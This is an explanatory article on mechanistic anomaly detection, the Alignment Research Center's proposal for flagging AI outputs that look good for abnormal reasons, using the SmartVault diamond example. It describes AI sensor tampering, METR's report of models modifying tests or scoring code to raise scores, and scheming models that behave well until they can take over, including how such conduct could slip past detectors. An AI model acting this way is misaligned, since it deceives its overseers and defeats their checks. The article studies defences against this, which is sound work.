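# Explanation granularity and the trade-off between false alarms and missed anomalies

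## Sensors that show success, and explanations of why they do

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of catching an AI system whose results look good for the wrong reason. Its users would first explain, in terms of a model's internal computation, why the model's outputs normally look good. They would then flag any later output that arises in some other way. Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, developed the idea in the early 2020s. Their main worry was sensor tampering, which makes the sensors report a good outcome that did not happen. In a genuine success, the sensors report a good outcome because it happened.

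Whether the method works depends heavily on the explanation's granularity, which is how finely it separates the ways the same output can arise. A very detailed explanation leaves out harmless new ways of succeeding, so the detector flags those too, while a very loose one also covers tampering, so the detector misses it. No working general method exists, and most of the discussion uses small invented cases, the best known of which is a diamond in a vault.

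### The vault and the predictor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond. It has cameras and many actuators (devices such as doors and locks), which could stop even a sophisticated robber if operated in the right combination. The owner does not know how to do this, so an AI system does it for her. The system's central component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Later versions of the example add a pressure plate under the diamond that measures the weight on it.

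Most of the action sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, but she can watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. Engineers can train a second model to imitate her judgements, then use it to search a large number of plans for the one whose predicted readings score best.

The weakness is that the search ranks plans by their predicted readings, so a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can score as well as one that stops the robber. Xu gave a small example in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast. A robber is on his way, and the predictor's input is the position of five levers, which cost one dollar each to flip. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that keeps the robber out. Lever 4 simply switches on the first sensor, and lever 5 the second. Building the wall costs three dollars and tampering costs two,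 so a search for the cheapest plan with good readings returns the tampering. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, because the tampering really does produce good readings.

Extra sensors make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues favour them. But they are unwilling to rely on extra sensors, both because a complex enough plan might fool every sensor at once and because an owner who has to keep adding sensors to guard against her own security system is in an unstable position. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes similar tampering by real models, which tried, often successfully, to raise their scores on programming and AI research tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

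If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its computation must somewhere reflect the tampering. Getting such facts out of a model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The obvious approach is to train an add-on, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on easy cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in hard ones.

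Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the action sequence, so it answers "yes" whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person. Their answers match on the simple cases, so the training data give no reason to expect one over the other. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this difficulty by checking only whether a prediction came about in the usual way, without asking the predictor any questions.

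### What counts as an explanation

The predictor often outputs a video of a diamond sitting undisturbed in a vault. This needs an explanation because such a video is a very specific pattern. It involves millions of pixels, the views from different cameras agree, and the diamond keeps its shape and position over time.

One possible answer is that engineers trained the model to match reality, and diamonds in reality behave like this. This is correct, but it does not help detect tampering, because it applies equally well to an accurate prediction of what a tampered camera will show. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* therefore leaves the model's history out of the explanation. After training, the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, are fixed, and together with the input they determine the output. An explanation here is an account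 of how this particular computation produces this pattern on this range of inputs.

The contents of the explanation depend on the model. A crude predictor might have a list of objects and a built-in rule that objects persist, in which case the explanation relies on that rule. A predictor that simulates physics has no such rule, and the explanation is that the diamond looks steady because photons keep reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. In either case, people don't need to be able to read the explanation, as long as a computer can use it.

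A mathematical proof would be the most reliable kind of explanation, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect to get proofs for large networks. According to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, this is because a proof must allow for every way a network's parts could interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour in question. ARC instead works with heuristic arguments, which are step-by-step estimates that treat quantities as independent unless someone has given a reason to link them. A heuristic argument is weaker than a proof, and later arguments can revise it.

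Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate this with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number between 1 and N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is extraordinarily difficult, so the heuristic argument treats the two events as independent and multiplies:

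P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ (1/ln N) × (1/ln N) = 1/(ln N)²

This gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. Further facts change the estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also overturn the result completely. The same multiplication for x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

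The same reasoning applies to the vault. Suppose, as Xu does in his conversation with Filan, that a camera and a weight sensor each report a diamond half of the time. If they were independent, both would report one a quarter of the time. But suppose both do so half of the time. The explanation for the difference is that the same diamond causes both readings. An explanation of the good readings consists of many such links, each accounting for part of the regularity that the assumption of independence missed.

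Nobody has yet formalized this kind of reasoning. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a reasonable rule for combining heuristic arguments should have, and know of no rule that has all six. They also show that a one-sided selection of valid arguments can move an estimate further from the truth, which cannot happen with proofs. That matters if the explanation comes from a source with an interest in the result.

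### The procedure

The starting point is a trusted set, a collection of examples in which people are confident that no tampering took place. For the vault, these might be cases in which a person or a weak AI system chose the actions, and the actions were simple enough for people to follow. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, who test a detector on real image and language models with hidden triggers planted in them, use the term more broadly for samples on which a model behaves normally. The procedure then has two steps:

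1. Find an explanation of why the model predicts good readings on the trusted set.
2. For each new case in which the model predicts good readings, check whether that explanation still applies, and flag the case if it does not.

The Alignment Research Center applies this idea to a heist. The explanation from the trusted set is that the diamond looks steady because photons reflect off a stable arrangement of atoms. Between two frames of video, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake. The picture does not change, but now this is because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not restore the old explanation, because the arrangement of atoms normally lasts because small disturbances cannot shift it, whereas here someone designed an enormous disturbance to leave it unchanged.

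ARC also thinks that if the robber did something after which the diamond still appeared on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond. This makes the test very powerful, but it also makes the test depend heavily on the explanation, since any mistake in the explanation becomes a mistake about what "safe" means.

Erik Jenner, a researcher outside ARC, has described a version that replaces heuristic arguments with partial circuits, which are pieces of the network's own computation. In his toy example, the predictor first computes whether the diamond is safe, gone but pictured on a screen in front of the camera, or visibly gone. A later part of the network outputs "diamond on camera" in either of the first two cases. Researchers who study the network only on trusted inputs will find the connection from "diamond safe" to "diamond on camera",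 but they will leave the part that handles screens unexamined because it never affected anything on those inputs.

In a case of tampering, "diamond on camera" is on even though its only cause in the partial circuit is off, and the detector flags this mismatch. It would do so even if the researchers didn't know what any of the parts stood for, so Jenner's version doesn't require humans to fully understand the network. It is also closer to work that interpretability researchers already do. It leaves open which circuits to search and how to search them efficiently.

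ARC states the problem in a general form that does not depend on vaults. Let f be a function that takes an input and returns a number, made up of the AI model together with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond appears to be. On the trusted set the value of f varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, the quantity of interest is the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

and the question is how much of this deviation comes from the same reasons that make f vary on the trusted set.

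Suppose f is the number of predicted frames, out of 100, in which the diamond is clearly visible. On the trusted set, f averages 80 and rises and falls with the brightness of the lamps. A new plan scores 100, a deviation of 20. If the plan turns up the lamps, and the known effect of the added brightness is 20 frames, the normal reasons account for the whole deviation and there is nothing to flag. If the lamps stay as they were and the increase comes from a part of the network that made no difference on the trusted set, the normal reasons account for none of it. If they account for 12 of the 20 frames, someone has to decide whether the remaining 8 are enough for a flag.

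The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that real explanations will rarely divide up so neatly, because the reasons interact. Theoretical progress has also been slow. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 update, one of ARC's researchers writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Work on it is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC's wider aim has not changed. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and address misalignment.

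### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Ordinary anomaly detection is much older than this. A widget factory can measure each widget and hold back those several standard deviations from the average, without knowing in advance what a bad widget looks like. The same technique would pick out inputs to an AI system that differ from those in the trusted set.

Mechanistic anomaly detection can disagree with a detector that looks at inputs. In an example from Xu, a network learns to add during training and then receives two numbers larger than any it has seen before. A detector that looks at inputs would flag them, but a mechanistic detector should not, provided the network adds them by the procedure it has always used. Conversely, an input may look ordinary while the network computes its output by a procedure it did not use on the trusted set.

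A flag therefore means only that the reasons the sensors show success have changed, which can happen without tampering. A benign new strategy is a way of genuinely succeeding that does not occur in the trusted set. If no robber appeared in the trusted set, the wall in Xu's lever example is a benign new strategy, and a detector that flags it raises a false alarm, because the success is genuine. If the detector does not flag levers 4 and 5, which are cases of tampering, that is a miss.

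After a false alarm, the owner spends time investigating the plan, or loses it if she throws out everything the detector flags. In this example, that could be the only plan that would have stopped the robber. If the detector misses an anomaly, she loses the diamond and may not find out for a long time, because the camera and the pressure plate still show it in place. The readings are equally good in both cases, so she cannot use them to learn how often either error occurs.

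## How the level of detail decides what is flagged

Paul Christiano illustrates the problem of false alarms with a diagram in the Alignment Research Center's account of the method. It shows three ways the diamond can come to look safe. In the first, nobody tries to steal it. In the second, somebody tries and the AI system stops the theft with a clever defence. In both cases, the camera shows the diamond and the pressure plate registers its weight because the diamond is safe in the vault. The third is sensor tampering.

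Suppose, for illustration, that a vault produces 1,000 good readings. In 900, nobody tried to steal the diamond. In 98, a clever defence stopped a theft. In the other 2, the diamond was gone and the AI system's plan included tampering with the sensors. The trusted set comes from an earlier period in which no robber appeared.

At least three explanations fit every case in that trusted set. One is that nobody tried to steal the diamond. Another is that the diamond is there and the sensors detect it. A third is that the AI system works to make the cameras show a diamond, and is good at it. The table shows how a detector would treat the 1,000 new readings under each explanation.

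| Explanation | Readings covered | Readings flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal the diamond | 900 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| The diamond is there and the sensors see it | 998 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI works to make the cameras show a diamond | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These explanations differ only on cases outside the trusted set, so a good fit to that set is no reason to prefer one over another.

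The no-theft explanation catches both cases of tampering, but 98 of its 100 flags are false alarms. Christiano writes that anomaly detection may "work too well", because it flags a creative defence just as it flags tampering. Keenan and colleagues define an anomaly as an output that arises from mechanisms absent from the trusted set. This definition suits the hidden triggers they study, but it would also cover a defence that the AI system had never needed before.

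In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vaniver objected that the unusual cases are typically the important ones. If people want an AI system to find a cure for a cancer that nobody can yet treat, no trusted example of the cure exists, so the cure cannot work "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can stay healthy for a different one. This is the same distinction as in the middle row of the table, which covers any defence as long as the diamond is there and the sensors see it.

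### Why the middle level is hard to find

Christiano could write "diamond safe" on his diagram because he invented the example. A trained network is a large collection of unlabeled numbers, so somebody has to work out which part of its computation, if any, corresponds to the diamond being safe.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a deliberately simplified version of this search. Researchers look for a single neuron that represents the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. They check that switching the neuron on leads the model to predict a human face, and that the neuron tends to be on when a person would be there. If the neuron represents that belief, it will be off when the model expects someone to tamper with the camera.

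In the vault example, these checks are weaker than they look. Suppose one neuron stands for "nobody is trying to steal the diamond", another for "the diamond is safe" and a third for "the camera will show a diamond". All three are on in every case in the quiet trusted set. Adding a few plain thefts, in which the camera shows an empty pedestal, does not help, because all three are off in those cases. Switching the neurons on one at a time does not separate them either, because each leads to a predicted picture of a diamond. A researcher who picks the no-theft neuron gets the false alarms in the table, and one who picks the camera neuron misses the tampering. The researcher would need a case in which a defence stopped a theft to separate the no-theft neuron from the diamond-is-safe neuron, and a case of tampering to separate the diamond-is-safe neuron from the camera neuron, but a trusted set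 by definition contains no tampering.

ARC does not expect a single neuron to do this in practice, because the belief may lie in a pattern across many neurons or some complicated function of them. ARC thinks the main technical risk in its plan is failing to find explanations specific enough to distinguish a real face from a tampered camera.

A suitable dividing line may not always exist. In the same Alignment Research Center (ARC) discussion, Christiano explored this question with an example from arithmetic. The test takes a whole number n and checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. They do for every prime n, but also for a few numbers that are not prime, such as 561. The test gives the same output for two different reasons, and a small change to it can tell them apart. In every example Christiano knew with two clearly distinct mechanisms, some efficient procedure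 could separate them, and he asked for counterexamples. A few well-behaved examples don't settle the question for large networks. ARC says that it has neither a strong argument that good and bad actions can always be told apart efficiently, nor a compelling case in which they cannot.

### Adding conditions and moving the cut

An explanation works as a list of conditions, and a case must meet all of them to avoid a flag. Let C be the set of cases that the explanation covers, G the genuine successes and T the cases of tampering. Then

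false alarms = cases in G that lie outside C

misses = cases in T that lie inside C

Adding a condition can remove cases from C but never add any. Each genuine success it removes becomes a false alarm, and each case of tampering it removes is no longer a miss. So adding a condition never reduces the number of false alarms and never increases the number of misses.

How much the errors change depends on which condition is added. The goal explanation in the table covers all 1,000 readings. If the owner also requires that the diamond be there, she excludes only the 2 cases of tampering, so misses fall from 2 to 0 without adding false alarms. If she then requires that nobody tried to steal the diamond, she also excludes the 98 defences, which adds 98 false alarms and catches no more tampering, because none is left. Someone judging an explanation can check, for each condition, which genuine successes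 and which kinds of tampering would violate it.

An explanation's length is a poor guide to its strictness. "Nobody tried to steal the diamond, or a wall stopped the robber" is longer than "nobody tried to steal the diamond", but it covers more cases because it allows a second way for the diamond to stay safe.

Adding a condition to an explanation can help catch an anomaly but can also cause false alarms. Filan (2023) described to Mark Xu an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well if it is before day 50, and otherwise attacks. Xu supposed that training lasts only until day 40. A full explanation of the system's good behaviour must mention that the check has always come out the same way, so on day 50 the explanation fails and the detector flags the system. Xu hoped to flag any quantity that was constant in training and then changes, but he acknowledged that this could flag too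 much. For example, if every date in training came before 2024, the detector would also flag a harmless model the first time it read a 2024 date.

Replacing a condition, unlike adding one, can make an explanation cover cases it did not cover before. Suppose the owner's explanation is "the vault door stayed shut, so the diamond stayed inside". The door stayed shut in all 900 cases without a theft, in 60 of the 98 defences, and in 1 of the 2 cases of tampering, when the robber came through the roof. This explanation therefore produces 38 false alarms and 1 miss.

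If the owner adds the condition that nobody tried to steal the diamond, the miss disappears but the false alarms rise to 98. If she replaces the door condition with the requirement that the diamond be there and the sensors detect it, both errors fall to zero. The door was the wrong place to cut the chain of events, because the diamond can be safe when the door is open or gone when it is closed. When a detector makes both kinds of error, it is worth looking for a better place to cut before adding or removing detail at the current one.

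### Explanations in terms of goals

The loosest explanation in the table accounts for the good readings by what the AI system is trying to do. Such explanations are teleological, meaning they rely on an agent's goal and its skill in reaching that goal. David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans, points out that people depend on them all the time. He expects food on the shelves of a shop because stocking them is the employees' job and they are fairly competent, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, so he expects any workable explanation of an AI system's success to include some teleological steps.

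A goal explains a result equally well however the agent achieved it. If the whole explanation is that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it covers both guarding the diamond and faking the picture. The same problem can arise at a later step. Suppose the AI hires guards and tells them to keep the diamond on camera. The explanation that they were competent and did their job covers both guards who watched the door and guards who taped a photograph over the lens. Matolcsi never learned where ARC would draw the line. In a 2026 reply, ARC agreed that when an AI system builds another one, both people and the system that built it will be uncertain whether the new system is aligned.

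Filan raised a version of this problem with Xu, suggesting that if the AI wanted the sensors to report a diamond, that single fact seems to explain why both did. Xu answered that the explanation has to be more detailed. Wanting a result does not make a particular action produce it, so the explanation must also cover how the action affected the camera and how it affected the weight sensor. In the Alignment Research Center discussion, Christiano similarly said that a heuristic argument must include which internal quantities are correlated and why, not just the claim that a predictor works.

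These requirements rule out the crudest goal-based explanations but don't specify how much detail is enough. Xu conceded that there is a "compelling sense" in which "the AI wanted it" is a valid explanation.

The difficulty is greatest with a scheming model, which behaves well only until it can safely pursue its own aims. Filan drew a comparison with a person learning chess, who has to think about new things, such as tempo and position, but reasons in the same general way as before. A detector needs a loose explanation to accept this kind of novelty, but at that level "wait until you can take over, then do it" is also one unchanging way of reasoning. Xu called the objection "extremely valid" and restated it using the example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want the AI to deflect the meteor in some unprecedented way, but the AI might instead use the distraction to start a rebellion.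 Both would be new responses to a new event.

Matolcsi makes the same point about motives. A scheming model behaves well during training because that helps it gain power later, and it eventually betrays its users to gain power. Its reason, described broadly, is the same in both cases. The model may also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion while people were collecting the trusted set, in which case the betrayal is not entirely new.

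Christiano's answer, given in the Alignment Research Center discussion, is to look one step below the motive. Suppose that the model considers, before each answer, whether to tell the truth or turn on its users:

1. On the trusted set it always decides to tell the truth.
2. Replacing that decision with a fixed "tell the truth" would change nothing on the trusted set, so an explanation with the decision fixed accounts for the trusted behaviour just as well.
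3. When the model later decides to lie and reports that the diamond will stay in the vault, this explanation does not account for the lie, and the detector flags the answer.

Erik Jenner similarly argues that the explanation "the AI is pursuing its goals" is incomplete unless it also covers why the AI thinks a particular output serves those goals. He hopes that this fuller explanation would include the AI's belief about whether it can take over now.

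The answer is good if the decision is a separate step in the computation and a search can find it, but it has the same drawback as Xu's rule about constant quantities. A vault system that always chose walls in the trusted set has also made a constant decision, and an explanation with that decision fixed would flag its first trapdoor. To avoid this, the search would have to fix the decision to be honest and leave the choice of defence free, but the trusted set does not distinguish the two.

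Preferring simple explanations does not obviously help either. The research notes *MAD Agenda* consider a model that plans to do something harmful. "It normally acts normally" is a simpler explanation of its behaviour than one that also mentions the exceptions, but it is a worse one. The notes leave open how much completeness a detector should give up for simplicity.

### How common false alarms would be

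Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw a boundary that separates tampering from all benign new strategies. In his example, nobody in the trusted set has used nanobots. A robber then builds a swarm of them to seize the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary could include this in the usual explanation and still leave tampering out as an anomaly.

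According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would raise false alarms in cases like this one, but they disagreed with him about how strange a case would have to be. He expected constant false alarms, even when a robber just used a slightly different type of drilling machine. His colleagues thought only more outlandish events would set off the detector, as long as the AI was otherwise harmless and had not tampered with anything. Matolcsi was not sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could predict.

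We can work out some of what will be flagged without an algorithm, because it depends on what the explanation mentions. If the explanation covers how robbers break in and how the AI stops them, a new drill may well affect what is flagged. If the explanation starts from the diamond's presence in the vault, neither the drill nor the AI's swarm is relevant.

The nanobot case is harder even then. The explanation "the diamond is in the vault and the sensors see it" covers it, but "the diamond never moved" does not, and both are true of every quiet case in the trusted set. Christiano's physical account of why a diamond looks steady, which relies on its atoms staying in a stable arrangement, is compatible with either explanation. So the middle level in the table is a range of explanations, and a careless choice within it brings back some of the false alarms.

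Christiano thinks the method would be useful even if it ruled out some new strategies. In the Alignment Research Center's account, he argues that an AI system could still carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the readings came about in the normal way. This is somewhat reassuring if false alarms would be as rare as Matolcsi's colleagues believe, but if Matolcsi is right, the owner would have to investigate or give up a plan every time a robber bought new equipment.

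### Three choices that set the level

"Level of detail" combines three separate choices. The most obvious is the tolerance, ε, which is the share of normal behaviour that the explanation may leave out. Suppose that a trusted set of 1,000 cases contains 990 quiet days and 10 on which the AI system built a wall to stop a robber. An explanation that has to cover every case must include walls. With a tolerance of 2%, the explanation can omit them, and if it does, a detector that relies on it will flag the next wall even though the trusted set contains ten.

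People also have to decide how far back the explanation reaches. It can begin with the AI's reasons for building a wall, with the wall, with the diamond, or with the light that enters the camera. If it begins with the wall, a trapdoor is an anomaly. If it begins with the light, a glass copy of the diamond is not flagged, because the camera records its light in the normal way. Xu told Filan that he wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be there "for any reason", which means the explanation should begin with the diamond. ARC proposes finding that point without a label by looking for the latest common cause of the sensor readings, the last event on which they all depend before their causal paths separate.

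Finally, every explanation takes some things as given. It is usually harmless to assume that gravity will not change overnight, but it is dangerous to assume that the camera shows whatever is in the vault, or that the AI behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, because tampering and scheming break those assumptions. ARC's researchers use the term "empirical regularities" for patterns that an explanation accepts from the data without explaining them further.

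A good decision on one of these points does not make up for a bad one on another. For example, an explanation may cover every trusted case and begin at the diamond but still miss a tampered camera, because a working camera is one of its assumptions.

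## Choosing how much of the normal behaviour an explanation must cover

A detector that used a complete explanation of the good readings would accept tampered cases as normal, because the explanation would cover tampering too. On a quiet evening, a predictor may put the chance of good readings at 98%, and a tiny part of that 98% may come from the possibility that somebody fakes them. The computation behind the predictions can therefore include tampering even if the trusted set contains none. For this reason, Christiano writes in an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's account that he expects the best explanation to list tampering alongside the legitimate mechanisms.

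Something has to be left out, but the parts of the explanation carry no labels to show which of them are bad.

### The worst-case rule

Christiano's procedure relies on something people may know even without labels, which is that the bad reasons are rare. It has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of why the model often predicts good readings on the trusted set.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, larger than the combined share of that behaviour that comes from tampering and other bad reasons.
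3. Consider every sub-explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. Christiano calls these "plausibly good", since any of them might be the full set of good reasons.
4. For a new case with good readings, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of it. The share it accounts for is the case's score, and a low score leads to a flag.

In the simplest setting, N separate reasons produce good readings, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set of reasons S is plausibly good if

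sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

Let r_k be the share of the new good reading that reason k accounts for. Then

score = the smallest value, over all plausibly good S, of the sum of r_k over S

Taking the smallest value protects against missed anomalies. If the bad reasons make up less than ε, the true set of good reasons is itself plausibly good, so the score cannot exceed the share it accounts for. In a case due entirely to tampering, that share is zero, so the detector flags the case even though nobody has identified which reason was the tampering. However, the detector also treats every sufficiently rare reason as possible tampering.

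Xu described the underlying idea to Filan as a mismatch. Suppose that each sensor occasionally malfunctions, but both malfunction together in only one case in a thousand. An explanation that assumes this never happens still covers 99.9% of the training behaviour, but it covers none of the behaviour in a case where both sensors have malfunctioned. Xu would be suspicious whenever an omission matters so little on average and so much in the case at hand.

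### Four reasons and three tolerances

Suppose the explanation of the vault's good readings contains four reasons:

- A: nobody tried to steal the diamond (70%)
- B: a wall stopped the robber (25%)
- C: a trapdoor stopped the robber (4.99%)
- D: somebody tampered with the sensors (0.01%)

The table shows what happens to new cases that arise from just one of these reasons.

| Tolerance | What a sub-explanation can leave out | What the detector flags | Error |
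|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Nothing | Nothing | Misses D |
| 0.1% | D | D | None |
| 6% | C, D or both | C and D | False alarms on C |

At 6%, a sub-explanation without trapdoors still qualifies because it covers 95.01% of the behaviour. The detector has no information showing that trapdoors are harmless, so it flags them.

When a case has a single reason, the rule simply compares that reason's share with the tolerance ε. Any tolerance from 0.01% to just under 4.99% gives the right answers here, a nearly five-hundredfold range, so a rough estimate would be enough. But the range is this wide only because tampering is much rarer than the rarest genuine reason. If a guard dog also stopped the robber in 0.005% of cases, any tolerance large enough to catch the tampering would also flag the dog.

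When there are several reasons for the predicted good readings, the owner must also decide how low a score must be before she acts on it, because the tolerance ε does not determine this. Suppose a new plan builds a wall and also tampers with the sensors, and the wall accounts for 60% of the predicted good readings. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the plan scores 60%, because the worst sub-explanation leaves out the tampering.

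### Gliders and acorns

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (paulfchristiano, 2022) applies the rule to the Game of Life, which is simple enough to calculate. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across empty space.

Scientists who don't know the rules watch two sensors on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings, then look inside the model for an explanation of the correlation.

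In Christiano's illustration, the explanation includes three ways for the pattern to arise. A glider can travel from one sensor to the other (0.004% of time steps), both sensors can fire by coincidence (0.0001%), or an acorn, a small pattern that spreads as it grows, can set off both (0.000001%). Christiano isn't sure that an acorn could do this, but uses it to stand for any rare mechanism.

The result depends on both the threshold and what the scientists want to explain. On these figures, coincidences make up about 2.4% of the patterns. A sub-explanation that must cover 99.9% of the patterns has to include some coincidences, so the detector would accept a coincidence as a glider. But coincidences contribute nothing to the correlation between the sensors, which is the excess over what independence predicts. If the scientists explain the correlation instead, they can ignore coincidences.

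Christiano then supposes that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for 0.01%. The scientists insist that an explanation cover at least 99.9%, a tolerance of 0.1%. An explanation without acorns still covers 99.99%, so the detector flags every acorn. An explanation without gliders covers only 0.01%, so no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave them out.

The same threshold also rejects some gliders. A glider may run into debris and start to fall apart, then hit a second piece of debris that restores it. It reaches the second sensor, but the detector will probably flag it unless such recoveries are common enough to exceed the tolerance. Christiano doesn't expect any particular kind of crash to be that common. He allows for an exception if there is a systematic reason why gliders survive many different kinds of crash. A hundred rare recoveries could then count as one fairly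 common reason, and the false alarms would stop. (Gliders from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing them, cause false alarms too, but because the explanation reaches back to how gliders form.)

### When every reason is rare

In Christiano's extreme example, the diamond can look safe for a billion equally common reasons, perhaps a billion types of object permanence, and the tolerance is one in a billion. If the diamond looks safe in a new case because of type 79,927,168, a sub-explanation can leave that type out because its share equals the tolerance, and the case scores zero. The same is true of every other type, so the detector flags every case, even ordinary ones.

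This can happen with far fewer reasons. If twenty defences each account for 5% of the good readings, the detector flags every good reading at a tolerance of 5% and none at 4%. The tolerance limits how much any one sub-explanation leaves out, but the detector can use a different sub-explanation for each new case. So with a tolerance of 5%, more than 5% of normal cases can cause false alarms.

One remedy is to make ε smaller. This works if tampering is rarer than every genuine reason, but the owner then needs evidence that tampering is that rare, which is hard to get when the rate is one in a billion.

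Christiano instead proposes asking the AI system for a distribution over plans that relies on the various reasons in roughly their normal proportions. Leaving out one type of object permanence then removes only a billionth of what makes the distribution succeed, so it scores almost 100%. If a tenth of the distribution's good readings came from tampering, it would score at most 90%. The owner can draw a plan at random from a high-scoring distribution, knowing that the chance of tampering is small. But she can't pick her favourite plan from it, because the rare tampering may be what makes that plan stand out.

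Christiano considers these false alarms "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable" compared with those that a genuinely new situation causes. That seems fair if the reasons are few and their shares are known. It is harder to accept for a large network, where nobody can yet count the reasons or clearly separate them.

### Splitting by cases

Dividing a reason makes each piece rarer, and a loose definition of "sub-explanation" puts no limit on the division. Suppose the good readings are spread evenly over the day, so that each of the 1,440 minutes accounts for about 0.07% of them. The argument "the diamond is safe and the sensors see it, and it is not 3:07 a.m." then covers 99.93% of the behaviour, so it is plausibly good at a tolerance of 0.1%, but it does not cover a case from 3:07 a.m. A similar argument can exclude any other minute, so the detector would flag every case.

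A smaller tolerance does not help, because every new input has some property rare enough to fall within it, such as the exact brightness of a thousand pixels. The search can always find an argument that assumes this property is absent. Ordinary logic permits this, because proving that X is common and that X implies Y proves that Y is common, even if the proof of the second step never uses X.

A good rule should distinguish conditions that are part of the computation from those that are not, rather than ban conditions altogether. In Filan's example of an AI system that attacks on day 50, the date check is a real step in the computation, and the detector should flag a change in its result. The time of day plays no such role in keeping the diamond safe.

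paulfchristiano's post suggests two ways of doing so through the structure of the argument. The detector could check whether an argument actually uses its assumption. If the argument for the diamond's safety works just as well at 3:07 a.m., it would count as covering that case, whatever time it claims to assume. Alternatively, researchers could settle on one explanation at the start and allow the search only to remove parts of it. If the original explanation never mentions the time, then with luck no selection of its parts will either. The Alignment Research Center's account compares this to picking terms out of a sum, as opposed to training a classifier that can call any case good or bad.

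Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give an arithmetic example in which the terms are easy to see. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, the best guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and all twenty proofs together give the exact sum, 78. A sub-explanation here is a choice of which proofs to keep. Leaving one out returns the estimate for its digit to 4.5, and the explanation has no parts other than the proofs.

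Nobody has shown how to divide the explanation of a trained network this cleanly. The same paper describes an algorithm for estimating the output of logic circuits. The algorithm meets two basic requirements, but its estimates change when somebody adds an uninformative argument. An estimator with that flaw would be a poor defence against irrelevant conditions like the time of day.

Both structural proposals therefore remain unproven. Christiano called them plausible in 2022, but the Alignment Research Center has since paused most of its work on the method.

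Another option is to use only the simplest argument that covers 1 − ε of the behaviour. A pointless clause about 3:07 a.m. makes an argument longer, so this rule would choose the version without it. ARC originally hoped this approach would work. It still thinks the approach works better than other ways of penalizing bad reporters, including complexity penalties on the reporter itself, but does not think it always works and has stopped focusing on it. The approach also loses the protection of the worst-case rule. The simplest argument for the glider correlation may also cover acorns, and the detector would then accept them even though another argument could have excluded them.

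### Setting the tolerance in practice

How low ε can be set depends on how confident people are that the trusted set is clean. Xu told Filan that if a million samples contain no bad behaviour, its rate can't be much higher than one in a million. By a standard calculation, if n independent samples contain no tampering, the tampering rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. About 3,000 clean samples would therefore support a tolerance of 0.1%, while a tolerance of one in a billion would require about 3 billion.

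The calculation assumes that people would have noticed any tampering in the trusted set, and that the predictor's estimate of how often tampering happens is about right. If that estimate is too high, tampering takes up a larger share of the explanation than we would expect from the count, and ε has to be larger too.

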